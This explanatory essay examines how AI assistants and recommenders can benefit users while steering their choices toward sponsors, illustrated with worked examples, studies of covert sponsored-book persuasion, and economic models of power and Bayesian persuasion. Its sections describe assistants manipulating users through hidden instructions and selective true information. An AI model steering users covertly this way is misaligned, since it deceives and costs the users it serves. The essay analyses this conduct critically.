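# How AI systems can benefit users and still influence them, and how that influence is measured

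## Benefit and influence as two separate comparisons

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Recommender systems choose and order what people see in a video feed, a music app or an online shop. People use both because they save time, explain unfamiliar subjects and find things a person would not have found alone. Both also affect what people choose and believe, and the companies that run them often earn more from some choices than from others.

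Suppose a woman who knows nothing about vacuum cleaners asks an AI shopping assistant to recommend one. She buys a decent machine, much better than the one she would have picked herself. Its maker pays the assistant's operator for each sale, and an equally capable assistant without such a deal would probably have led her to a different and better machine. She gained compared with what she would have bought without help, but the assistant also steered her away from what she would have bought with equally good help and no sponsor. The two claims are compatible because they compare her purchase with different alternatives.

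Researchers have deliberately built assistants of this kind. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment with e-books in which one set of instructions told the assistant to help participants choose a book and to convince them, without their noticing, to pick sponsored titles.

*Benefit* is how much better off the user is with the system than without it. *Influence* is how far the user's choices or beliefs differ from what they would be under a stated *baseline*, the alternative situation used for comparison. This measured difference is distinct from power, which is the ability to change another party's choices or options. *Steering* is influence directed at an outcome that the system or its operator favours. An assistant that talks a user into seeing a dentist influences her, but it steers her only if it or its operator favours that outcome. A *neutral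 assistant* has the same ability as the actual one but pursues only the user's own aim. The *cost of steering* is how much worse off the user is with the actual assistant than with a neutral one.

### A worked example

Suppose a shop sells product A, worth 85 to the user on a scale of value after price, and sponsored product S, worth 60. Users who shop alone get 50 on average, since many of them buy something unsuitable or give up. A neutral assistant leads 80% of users to A and, because it sometimes makes mistakes, 20% to S. Its users get 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80 on average. A steering assistant leads 60% of users to S and the rest to A, so its users get 0.4 × 85 + 0.6 × 60 = 70 on average.

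The benefit of the steering assistant is 70 − 50 = 20. Its influence, measured against the neutral assistant, is 60% − 20% = 40 percentage points. The neutral assistant's benefit is 80 − 50 = 30, so steering reduced the benefit to users by 10.

Now let S be worth 85 as well and leave everything else alone.

| | S worth 60 | S worth 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Average value, shopping alone | 50 | 50 |
| Average value, neutral assistant | 80 | 85 |
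| Average value, steering assistant | 70 | 85 |
| Benefit | 20 | 35 |
| Influence | 40 points | 40 points |
| Cost of steering | 10 | 0 |

The assistant moves as many users as before, but they lose nothing by it. Influence is the share of users moved, which is 0.4 in both cases. The average loss per user from steering is that share times the value each moved user loses: 0.4 × (85 − 60) = 10 in the first case and 0.4 × (85 − 85) = 0 in the second.

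Benefit can also change while influence stays the same. If S is 60 again and people shopping alone get 75 on average, the influence is still 40 points and the cost still 10, but the benefit is now 70 − 75 = −5, so users would do better to ignore the assistant. Neither benefit nor influence can be inferred from the other. An assistant may have changed the choices of users who are satisfied and better off, and a large shift in choices doesn't show that anyone lost by it.

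The e-book experiment partly fits this pattern. As *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) summarises it, persuasion by the assistant made the 2,012 participants much more likely to choose sponsored books than ordinary search placement did. Yet when participants chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar, their choices showed no significant decline in how much they valued it. A null result on one rough measure does not establish that participants were no worse off, and the size of the shift toward sponsored books could not have settled that question either.

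Steering can even leave users better off than neutral advice. If S were worth 95, an assistant that pushed S for money would serve users better than a neutral one that failed to notice how good S was. In economic theory, the same result can arise less accidentally. *A model of biased intermediation* (De Cornière and Taylor, 2019) studies sellers who adjust their offers to an adviser's bias. When the interests of sellers and consumers align, the favoured seller has reason to offer a better deal than its rival, and consumers can end up better off than they would without bias. When those interests conflict, the favoured seller offers a worse deal and the bias harms consumers. In the example, the steering itself could therefore move S's value above or below 60.

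These figures are averages, so some people can lose even when the average benefit is 20. If the assistant talks a user into S when she would have found A on her own, she loses 25. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) measures harm and benefit against what the person would have received under a default action, and shows formally that the difference in expected value between an action and the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Two assistants with the same average benefit can therefore differ in how many people they hurt.

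### The four combinations

The baseline for both benefit and influence here is having no assistant. The two vary independently, so all four combinations occur in ordinary life: benefit with influence, benefit without influence, harm with influence, and harm without influence.

| | The user chooses differently | The user chooses the same |
|---|---|---|
| Better off | A diner with a nut allergy asks about a menu and orders a safer dish. | A traveller has already picked a flight, and the assistant fills in the booking form for her. |
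| Worse off | A shopper agrees to an extended warranty that duplicates the cover on her bank card. | A user books the hotel he had in mind anyway, after a quarter of an hour of needless questions and a service fee. |

When the baseline is no assistant, the woman with the vacuum cleaner belongs in the same cell as the diner with the allergy, because both chose differently and both gained. Only a comparison with a neutral assistant separates them, since a neutral assistant would have told the diner the same thing.

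### The baseline decides the answer

Under the philosophers' counterfactual comparative account of harm, as stated in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. Applying this definition requires choosing a default to compare the decision with. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) gives the example of a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. The customer has harmed the waiter if the default is that waiters receive tips, but has only failed to benefit him if the default is no tip. According to the paper, reasonable people can disagree about the right default, and therefore about whether the customer harmed the waiter.

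Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied the retirement savings of employees at Oregon's public universities, some of whom invested through brokers who recommended funds with higher commissions. Until November 2007, the main alternative was a provider whose default was a money market fund, a low-risk holding close to cash. Brokers could add value compared with that default because their clients invested more in the stock market, which tends to return more over time. The plan then closed the broker service to new members and added a provider whose default was a target-date fund, which sets its mix of shares and bonds by the saver's age. Of the new members who went to that provider, 65% took the default. The brokers' clients had significantly lower returns after fees than target-date funds, and significantly lower returns for the risk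 they bore.

The brokers' advice was the same in both comparisons, but "no advice" meant something different in each, because it depends on what people fall back on when nobody helps them. Chalmers and Reuter could not assign advice at random, so they inferred from the change in the plan what broker clients would otherwise have held. This makes the size of the loss less certain than the reversal. The alternative to using an AI assistant is changing too, and could be a search engine, a knowledgeable friend or a rival assistant.

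Other people's behaviour is also part of the baseline. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports that American college students who actively used TikTok wanted $55 on average to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed on it. That looks like a large benefit, but these users would pay $24 on average to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6.

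In the paper's notation, u(1, X) is the value of using the product when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is the value of staying off it. The first question measures u(1, X) − u(0, X). The second approximates u(1, X) − u(0, 0), which compares using the product with a world where it does not exist. A student who leaves alone misses what her friends are doing, so u(0, X) is lower than u(0, 0) and the first measure makes the product look more beneficial than the second does. The sample was self-selected (only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey agreed to take part in the deactivation study), so the dollar amounts are uncertain for users in general. The change of sign matters more here than the amounts, because the same people using the same app count as gaining under the first comparison and losing under the second.

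Measuring influence requires a baseline, as measuring benefit does, and experiments do not always use the one a reader would assume. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared people who talked with a model to people who instead read information cards that favoured one side. The experiment therefore measures the difference between conversation and one-sided reading. The difference between conversation and balanced reading, or no reading, could be quite different.

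The difficulty is greater with recommender systems, because the system may change what the user wants. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) assume that any recommender influences preferences to some degree, and they test several baselines on simulated users. One baseline is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people's tastes change all the time and nobody wants a system that keeps them from changing. Their ideal baseline is how a user's tastes would change if she could see and digest all available content. No such user exists, so they use a recommender that shows items at random as a stand-in.

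They then scored two recommenders, one optimized for long-run engagement and the other for only the next interaction. The long-run system scored higher when judged by users' preferences at each moment (7.49 to 5.71). It scored lower when judged by their initial preferences (−0.08 to 1.99) or by the preferences they would have formed under random recommendations (−1.09 to 2.01). The researchers designed the simulation to reward shifting users' preferences, so these scores don't measure how often real systems do this. The results do show that a system can look better for users when judged by the preferences it has given them, even if it looks worse by the ones they would otherwise have had.

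### Why "neutral" is hard to specify

How much steering harms users depends on which assistant it is compared with, and that assistant usually does not exist. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) describes one with no reason to favour any merchant's revenue. It shows alternatives, does not invent availability, and tells a customer when nothing on offer meets her requirements. But it must still put one product first, mention some features before others and choose its adjectives. The layout of an answer can also change which product is recommended. In *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a request for a comparison table cut the rate at which OpenAI's GPT-4o recommended the sponsored option from 45% to zero. The paper's explanation is that price dominates in such a table. If so, the table also favours cheap products over durable ones.

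The political philosopher John Rawls distinguished neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), he held that the three could not be satisfied together and that neutrality of effect was impossible, because institutions inevitably influence the social climate in which people form their views. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) apply this argument to language models. They argue that even saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger, and that a middle position is itself a position. They conclude that neutrality comes in degrees and that developers should approximate it, for instance by presenting all reasonable views or openly labelling a slant.

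The definition of a neutral assistant used here requires neutrality of aim, meaning that the assistant pursues only the user's goal. This is coherent and less demanding than neutrality of effect, but many different assistants satisfy it. One might sort by price and lead 20% of users to S, while another might sort by reliability and lead 35% there. The steering assistant in the worked example has an influence of 40 points measured against the first and 25 points against the second, and its cost falls from 10 to 6.25. Both measurements are valid because the definition allows a range of baselines.

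A common way round this is to compare a system with itself. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as the probability that a product is recommended or selected with a commercial intervention, minus the probability without it, for the same user in the same situation. With the numbers above, that is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. This method is practical because an operator can run both versions. However, a model without a sponsor may still have leanings from its training data, and the method counts those as part of the baseline. It therefore isolates what the sponsor added, which is often what a regulator or user wants to know, but does not measure how well the unsponsored answer served the user.

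### Informing, persuading and manipulating

A figure for influence also doesn't distinguish between informing, persuading and manipulating. Informing is giving a person facts that bear on her choice without aiming at a particular answer, while persuading does aim at one. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes rational persuasion as appealing to a person's capacity to reason, for example by setting out what exercise does for the heart. Manipulating is influence that bypasses that capacity or exploits its weak points.

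Researchers disagree about what counts as manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) sorts accounts of it along four axes: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether harm results. Gabriel and colleagues treat covertness as typical of manipulation but not required. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulation as a harm in itself because it undermines a person's reasoning, and they ask separately whether the person ends up worse off. Whether manipulation wrongs someone who ends up better off is a separate moral dispute.

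If an assistant moved 40% of its users to S, its influence would be 40 percentage points whether it truthfully mentioned S's longer guarantee, argued that a guarantee should matter more to them than price, or falsely claimed that only two were left in stock.

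## Gains from trade and gains from power

If an assistant steers a shopper towards a worse product, she could switch to another assistant. Whether she does depends on how much she would lose by switching, which also determines how much the operator can take from her while still leaving her better off.

Economists call the total gain from an exchange its surplus. Suppose a user would pay at most 100 for a year of an AI assistant, which costs the provider 20 to supply. The exchange creates a surplus of 100 − 20 = 80, and the price determines how it is split. At a price of 30, the user gains 70 and the provider gains 10, while at 90 the user gains 10 and the provider gains 70. Both gain at any price between 20 and 100, so an exchange can benefit both of them under almost any split.

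The price stays at 30 because rivals offer an equally good assistant for 30. After a year, the assistant has stored her past conversations and she has got used to how it works. Suppose that switching would now cost her 40 in lost history and habits. A rival would give her a net benefit of only 100 − 30 − 40 = 30, so her provider can raise its price to 70 before she would gain by switching.

| | Free to leave, price 30 | Leaving costs 40, price 30 | Leaving costs 40, price 70 |
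|---|---|---|---|
| User's gain | 70 | 70 | 30 |
| Provider's gain | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Total surplus | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| What a rival would give her | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| What the provider can still take before she leaves | 0 | 40 | 0 |

At a price of 70, the user still gains 30 compared with having no assistant. The provider's *gain from trade*, meaning everything it gets because the exchange takes place, is 50. Of that, 40 is a *gain from power*, because the provider would get only 10 from a user who could leave freely. The distinction draws on older work in economics, sociology and international relations about how an exchange can benefit people and also expose them to control.

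### Taking the 40 as choices instead of money

The provider could also leave the price at 30 and steer her. If steering costs her 40 over the year, she gets 100 − 40 − 30 = 30, the same as at the higher price. If sponsors pay the provider 40 for the steering, it gets 50, also as before.

A price rise moves money from one side to the other without loss, but when a provider steers a user, the sponsor may pay much less than the user loses. If sponsors pay 15, the provider ends up with 25, and the user and provider together have 55 instead of 80. Some of the 25 they lose together may go to the sponsors as profit, and the rest is waste.

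The user can also see a price rise and compare it with rivals' prices, but she can't easily see what a neutral assistant would have recommended. She leaves when she *believes* that steering makes her worse off by more than 40, which may be long after it starts to. Hidden steering can harm her even when leaving is free, because she sees no reason to go.

### Power as a change in behaviour

The political scientist Robert Dahl gave one of the best-known definitions of power, quoted on the website Who Rules America: A has power over B insofar as A can make B act in a way that B otherwise wouldn't. Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) also proposes measuring power as the probability that B acts in a certain way if A intervenes, minus the probability if A does not. Qiu and Mei use the same subtraction to measure commercial influence.

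Under this definition, the assistant's provider exercises power when it raises the price, because a user who was free to leave would have gone to a rival instead of paying 70. But the provider also exercises power at the original price, since she would not have paid 30 if it had offered her nothing.

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1962 that such a measure leaves out costs. He wanted a description of power to include A's cost of exerting influence and B's cost of refusing, and he called the latter the strength of A's power. Suppose one provider's users would lose 6 by leaving and another's would lose 40. Both providers could raise the price by 5 and keep everyone, so the probability that users stay is the same for both. But the strength of power is 6 for the first provider and 40 for the second, which better indicates what each could demand next.

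### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence rises with how much B wants something that A helps to provide, and falls with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Someone building a house depends on a lender more if he badly wants the house, and less if other lenders would finance it. Emerson counted what B would lose by using the alternatives as part of B's dependence, so the 40 that the user would lose by moving is part of the user's dependence.

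On this account, A can have power over B without using it. The power shows in behaviour only when A demands something that B would rather not do. A provider that charges 30 to a user who would lose 40 by leaving has power over her, even if it has not yet gained anything from that power. People who understand freedom as non-domination object to such power even when nobody uses it. An operator may therefore have the power to steer users even if a test finds no steering in its assistant's answers today.

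Emerson also argued that power belongs to a relation rather than to a person or group. The same provider can have considerable power over a user whose work history is stored in its system and none over her neighbour who signed up yesterday. Each side also depends on the other, and Emerson defined a power advantage as the difference between the two sides' power. In money terms, if the locked-in user who pays 30 would lose 40 by leaving and the provider would lose 10, the provider has an advantage of 30.

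Once the price reaches 70, she would lose nothing by leaving, by this calculation, while the provider would lose 50. The provider has used up its power, and only the provider now depends on the other. A small measured loss from leaving can therefore mean either that a user was always free to go or that the provider has already taken everything her dependence allowed. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what the terms would have been if she could leave freely.

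Emerson describes four ways an unequal relation can become more equal. The weaker side can want less of what the stronger side offers, or it can find alternatives, for example by continuing to use a second assistant. The stronger side can come to value the weaker side more. Finally, the weaker side can close off the stronger side's alternatives, typically by forming a coalition. A provider with millions of users has little reason to worry if one threatens to leave, but it might worry if an organised group did.

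Emerson separated these changes from what he called cost reduction, in which the weaker side changes its values so that demands hurt less. He suggested that children may do this when they adopt their parents' rules as their own. A user who grows fond of the brands her assistant promotes has changed in the same way. A researcher who judges her choices by her new tastes will find that the steering harms her less. But she can't leave the assistant any more easily than before, and she is still exposed to the next demand.

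### Why a larger benefit can mean more power

Albert Hirschman made a related argument about countries in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). A country would lose its gains from trade if the trade stopped, so a partner that can stop the trade can use that loss as a threat. The publisher's summary of Hirschman's later essay *Beyond asymmetry* describes the book as tracing power to unequal economic relations and the possibility of manipulating them.

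The consequence is that a provider can increase its power by giving users more. Write *v* for what the assistant is worth to the user and *p* for its price, *v′* and *p′* for the best rival's value and price, and *s* for the cost of switching. The most that the provider can take before she leaves is

(*v* − *p*) − (*v′* − *p′* − *s*).

In the example this is (100 − 30) − (100 − 30 − 40) = 40. If the provider improves its assistant until it is worth 150, and rivals do not improve theirs, she gains 120 instead of 70 at the old price. She also has more to lose, so the provider can take (150 − 30) − 30 = 90 instead of 40.

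If rivals also improve their assistants to 150, she gains the same 120, but the provider can still take only 40, as before. The provider's power comes from the benefit she can't get elsewhere. For example, people benefit enormously from bread, but a baker in a town with twenty bakeries doesn't have much power over them.

The feature that increases an assistant's benefit to a user may also make the assistant harder to leave. Stored conversations let it fit its answers to her, but she would lose them if she switched. Deleting the history would remove both the benefit and the dependence, whereas letting her take it to a rival would keep the benefit and lower *s*.

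Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2024), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, describe this link in relations between countries. The forces that make economic integration worthwhile, such as specialisation and economies of scale, also make a relationship with a dominant power hard to replace. When almost everyone uses a payment system, it is more valuable, and a threat to cut someone off from it is more powerful. Countries can protect themselves by building alternatives, but Clayton and colleagues find a trade-off between that security and the gains from trade. A user who splits her work between two assistants to stay independent faces a smaller version of this trade-off, because neither assistant has her full history.

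### Measuring dependence by cutting the link

Hirschman argued that a country's dependence on a trading partner is determined by how well it could replace that partner. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026) say that he and most of those who followed him nevertheless used the observed volume of trade to measure dependence. Their paper, *Economic Power in International Trade*, instead simulates what would happen if a trading relationship ended.

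Their model starts from a table of who bought what from whom in 2022, covering 80 economies and 50 industries. They cut nearly all trade between one pair of countries at a time, for all 3,160 pairs. In the model, buyers turn to their remaining suppliers of the same input and sellers turn to their remaining customers, but they can't replace 30% of the trade that was cut. A factory that runs short of one input can't fully make up for it with others, so it produces less and its customers run short too. Once the shortages stop spreading, the model calculates each country's loss as a share of its economic activity.

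If two countries would lose shares *a* and *b* of their activity when cut off from each other, the asymmetry between them is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b*). It is 0 when the losses are equal and approaches 1 when *a* makes up nearly all of their sum. Canada and the United States both benefit from trade, but cutting them off from each other would reduce Canada's activity by 9.30% and that of the United States by only 1.01%, an asymmetry of (9.30 − 1.01) / (9.30 + 1.01) = 0.80.

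In the median pair of countries, a break in trade would cause one side to lose 4.4 times as large a share of its economic activity as the other. The ratio is below three to two in only one pair in seven. The United States would lose the smaller share in all 79 of its relationships, and China in 78 of its 79. The balance of trade explains almost none of these differences. The United States runs large deficits with China, yet it would lose 0.56% of its activity from a break, compared with 1.37% for China.

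The losses come from a model with fixed prices, so they describe the damage from a sudden break, before firms have time to build new supply lines. Their size depends heavily on the assumed share of trade that finds no new partner. Which side loses more depends less on the model's assumptions. Across 13 settings of its parameters, at least 99% of pairs kept the same stronger side. Differences in the size of the economies also explain a good part of the asymmetry, because the same dollar loss is a smaller share of a larger economy.

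Because of this effect of size, the ratio is a poor guide to a large AI company's power over one user, and the user's own loss is more informative. Suppose the provider has a million users and gains 10 from each. If one user leaves, it loses a millionth of its gain. If she would lose 40 of her 70 by leaving, the asymmetry is almost exactly 1. If she would lose only 1 of her 70, the asymmetry is still above 0.99, although the provider can now take only 1 from her instead of 40.

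### When dependence turns into influence

The side that depends less on a relationship doesn't necessarily have influence over what the other side does. *Economic interdependence, bargaining power, and political influence* (Wagner, 1988) uses bargaining theory to show this for states. The less dependent state can obtain political concessions only if trading economic resources for them leaves both states better off than bargaining over the economic gains alone.

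In the example, the provider can already charge the locked-in user 70, which leaves her with 30 and the provider with 50. Suppose a sponsor offers the provider 15 for steering that reduces the service's value to her by 10. The provider could then charge 58 and steer her. She would get 100 − 10 − 58 = 32 and the provider would get 58 + 15 − 20 = 53, so both would be better off. If the sponsor offered only 5, no price could leave both better off, and the provider would do best to charge 70 and not steer.

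That result holds only if the price can change and the user knows what she is giving up. If the assistant is free and the provider can't start charging for it, the provider gains by accepting a payment of 5 to steer her, even though the steering leaves her 10 worse off. The same is true if she doesn't notice the steering. Wagner's condition therefore gives users little protection in the cases that matter most for AI assistants, even if it holds for governments that know what they are trading.

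The economists Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis argue that voluntary exchange can involve power, even in competitive markets. Their main example is employment. An employer can't fully specify a worker's effort in a contract, so it pays her more than she could get elsewhere and threatens to dismiss her if she slacks. The threat works because she is better off than she would be in her next best job. On their account, A has power over B if A can use penalties or the threat of them to make B act in A's interest, and B can't do the same to A. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025), a survey of definitions of power, credits Bowles and colleagues with stressing that the change in B's behavior typically serves the powerful side, which Dahl's definition doesn't require.

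The locked-in user fits this account, because the provider can tell her to pay 70 or lose her history. A discount can give the provider similar power over a user who has no switching costs. Suppose rivals still charge 30 and the provider offers its assistant for 10 to anyone who accepts sponsored answers. The user saves 20, so she will accept choices by the provider that make the assistant worth up to 20 less to her. If the sponsored answers reduce the assistant's value to her by 15 and bring the provider 25, she gets 100 − 15 − 10 = 75, which is 5 more than a rival would give her. The provider gets 10 + 25 − 20 = 15, which is 5 more than it earned before.

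Like the worker's extra pay, the discount gives the user a benefit she could not get elsewhere, and she goes along with the provider's wishes to keep it. The analogy is imperfect because an employer needs the worker to put in effort, whereas an assistant's operator shapes the recommendations itself and only needs the user to keep using them.

### Whether a good offer is power

It seems odd to call this discount an exercise of power. She can refuse it and pay a rival 30, as before, so the provider has only added to her options. If accepting a good offer counted as submitting to power, every sale would be an exercise of power. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished offers from threats by whether a proposal makes things better or worse for the person than they would have been in the normal course of events.

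This test depends on what counts as the normal course of events. When the provider raises the price from 30 to 70, it is making the user an offer if she would otherwise have no assistant, because she gains 30 by accepting. With the same price and circumstances, it is making a threat if she would otherwise have kept paying 30, because she loses 40.

The answer also depends on why her alternatives are worse. The improved assistant is worth 150 to her, and rivals' are worth 100. If she can take her history with her, the provider can charge up to 80, which leaves her with the 70 that a rival would give her. The provider earns 50 more by making a better product, and she is no worse off than without the improvement. If she can't take her history, it can charge 120 and leave her with 30. Emerson and Hirschman would count everything she would lose by switching at the old price of 30, which is 90.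 The gain from power as defined here is only the 40 difference between the prices of 80 and 120. That gain is the same whether the provider blocked exports of her history or she simply formed habits, but the provider is more plainly responsible for it if it blocked exports.

De Luca describes a different approach, by Görlach and Motz, which measures a player's power by how much the outcome changes when other preferences replace that player's own. If the provider were given the user's preferences, its assistant would become neutral, and the change in recommendations would measure the provider's influence. This avoids picking a fair price as the baseline, but De Luca objects that Görlach and Motz leave researchers to choose at their own discretion which preferences to substitute.

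The discounted assistant is a good offer as long as rivals still sell an unsponsored one for 30. If so many users take the discount that those rivals close, the provider can raise the price or steer its users more. It can do so until the assistant is barely better for them than having none, and each user would still be right to accept.

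## How information can help a person and steer them at once

An operator can steer users by choosing which facts they see, even if all those facts are true, without offering discounts or penalising them for leaving. Kamenica (2019) uses "persuasion" to mean influencing behaviour by providing information, as opposed to changing people's incentives or making an action easier for them. His term covers simply informing people as well as arguing for a particular answer.

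A rational person who knows that her informant wants something from her can discount what she hears. Economic theory shows that this can protect her from losses, but that the informant can still steer her.

### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a judge who must convict or acquit a defendant. She considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, for example which forensic tests to order, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows which investigation he chose and why.

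Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because guilt is less likely than innocence, and she is right 70% of the time. If an investigation always uncovered the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants and never make a mistake. But the prosecutor gets more convictions from a less accurate investigation. The best one for him gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, 30 guilty and 30 innocent people get this result. The judge works out that each of them has a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict, so she convicts all 60 although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

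This works because evidence can't shift a rational person's beliefs in one direction on average. Here the judge ends up 50% sure of guilt in 60 cases and certain of innocence in 40, which averages to her starting belief of 30% (0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0%). The prosecutor can still choose how her beliefs spread around that average. He loses nothing when she becomes certain that someone is innocent, since she would have acquitted that person anyway, and those cases let him bring as many others as possible up to 50%.

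The judge is right about the 30 guilty people she convicts and the 40 innocent people she acquits. She is therefore right 70% of the time, the same as with no investigation, so the information changed 60 verdicts without helping her.

Suppose the investigation gives the result "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for 20% of the innocent ones. The judge convicts 30 + 0.2 × 70 = 44 people and judges 30 + 56 = 86 correctly.

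| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |
| "Guilty" for 20% of the innocent | 44% | 86% |
| "Guilty" for 3/7 of the innocent | 60% | 70% |
| "Guilty" for everyone | 0% | 70% |

With the 20% version, the judge is better off than with no investigation, but the prosecutor has still steered her. He gets 14 more convictions than he would if the investigation revealed the truth, and all 14 are mistakes. In general, if a share *x* of innocent defendants get the result "guilty", the judge gains 30 − 70*x* percentage points compared with no investigation and loses 70*x* compared with an investigation that reveals the truth. The two amounts always add up to 30, the value of full information, so the prosecutor's choice of *x* determines how much of that value the judge gets.

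The formula holds only up to *x* = 3/7. Above that, a defendant with a "guilty" result is probably innocent, so the judge ignores the result and acquits everyone. The judge's ability to ignore the result limits the prosecutor in the same way that a user's ability to leave limits a provider.

### Why a sender might leave the judge a gain

The prosecutor in the original model would choose the 3/7 version because it gives him more convictions, but he might choose the 20% version if he knew less about the judge. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend their model to people whose preferences the sender can't observe. Suppose half of all judges convict when they are at least 50% sure of guilt, the other half need to be at least 68% sure, and the prosecutor can't tell them apart. On average, he gets 30 convictions per 100 defendants with the 3/7 version, because only the lenient judges convict, and 44 with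 the 20% version, because both groups do.

He therefore does best with the 20% version, and lenient judges are right 86% of the time. If he could recognise a lenient judge, he would use the 3/7 version on her and she would gain nothing. Strict judges gain almost nothing either way, because they consider wrongful convictions so bad that 14 of them cancel out nearly all the good of convicting 30 guilty people. How much of the benefit a person keeps can therefore depend on how little the sender knows about her, and an assistant that stores years of her conversations knows a good deal.

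Frank advice can also steer people. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of a car salesman who tells some customers that a car isn't right for them. This makes him more credible to the other customers, and ideally for him, just credible enough that they buy. In their model, the seller's best strategy leaves customers no better off than if they had not bought the car. An assistant that sometimes advises against a sponsored product may therefore still be steering users towards it.

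A strong bias also doesn't always lead a sender to withhold information. In another of their examples, a lobbyist can fund a study for a politician who wants the best policy for society. The lobbyist always wants a higher policy than the politician does, but his preference depends partly on the facts. If his preferred policy rises by more than half a point for each point that the best policy rises, he does best to fund a study that reveals everything. If it rises by less than half a point, he does best to fund none. The extremity of his position doesn't affect this choice, because it lowers his payoff by the same amount whatever the study finds.

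### What the judge has to know

In the original model, the investigation can't leave the judge worse off on average because she understands it and can ignore it. Kamenica and Gentzkow conclude that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason.

The protection disappears if the judge misunderstands what the prosecutor is doing. Suppose she believes that he ordered a perfectly accurate test, when he ordered one that comes back positive for everybody. He truthfully reports a positive result each time. She convicts all 100 defendants and is right about 30 of them, far fewer than if she had ignored him. Users of an AI assistant are often more like this judge than the one in the original model, because they can't see the instructions behind its answers and may not know who pays its operator.

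A mistaken belief about how many defendants are guilty can also hurt the judge or help her. If she thinks 40% are guilty when only 30% are, the prosecutor can use a test that labels two thirds of the innocent "guilty". She still considers a defendant with that label 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts 77% of defendants, and only 53% of her verdicts are right. If she thinks 20% are guilty, the prosecutor has to use a test that labels only a quarter of the innocent "guilty", and about 83% of her verdicts are right.

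*Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds a similar pattern in a model of people who misjudge how two sides of a problem are connected. They lose to the sender when they overestimate how often both sides call for the same thing, and gain when they underestimate it.

Some departures from rationality don't cause this kind of harm. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026), the receiver doesn't update her beliefs correctly, yet persuasion never leaves her worse off on average than she would be without it. A sender who knows the size of the receiver's bias may leave her better or worse off than one who assumes she is rational. The harm therefore depends on both the kind of error and whether the sender can exploit it.

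An AI adviser can steer users even without a sponsor. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) considers an adviser that developers have optimised to seem helpful during the conversation. Such an adviser may overemphasise a product's surprising features because they make its answer more convincing. In the paper's numerical example, a rational user gains nothing from the adviser even though all its information is accurate. A user might reasonably look for a commercial motive, find none, and trust the answer too much.

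The original result also requires the prosecutor to commit to reporting every finding truthfully, even one he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow consider this commitment realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where people see the finding for themselves, as with a trial version of software. They also prove that a sender who can't commit never gains more from communicating than one who can.

Sometimes the sender can gain just as much without committing. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) gives conditions for this, which are harder to meet if the sender may have been unable to investigate. In the prosecutor example, the judge would then have to acquit whenever the prosecutor reported nothing, because otherwise the prosecutor would always stay silent. Some guilty defendants would go free because the prosecutor could not investigate, whereas his best investigation under commitment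 convicts all of them.

### Platforms that know what will mislead a user

The judge knows everything the prosecutor knows when the prosecutor chooses his investigation. But an online platform may have learned from other customers' behaviour which products will make a good first impression on a user, without the user knowing this herself. In *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2025) study when the platform's knowledge helps her and when it hurts her.

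In their model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products and sets the price. A product's quality is either 1 or 0. Bad news about a poor product reaches the user only after a delay. Some poor products are *glossy*, which means no bad news arrives until the gloss wears off. One of their examples is mobile games, which attract players with sophisticated graphics and easy early success before the company earns money from in-game purchases.

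Before the platform has AI, neither it nor the user knows which products are glossy. With AI, the platform can identify them from its data on similar users. The user knows some products are glossy but doesn't realise the platform can identify them, so she infers nothing from which products it offers.

The platform always charges what she believes the product is worth. Without AI, her beliefs are right on average, so she neither gains nor loses by buying. With AI, she gains if the platform offers products better than she thinks and loses if it offers worse ones. Suppose she gives every product a 50% chance of being good, and half of all poor products are glossy. She pays 0.50 at first. If the platform knows a product isn't glossy, the true chance that it is good is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 67%, so she gains 0.17 on average. If it is glossy, it is worth nothing and she loses 0.50.

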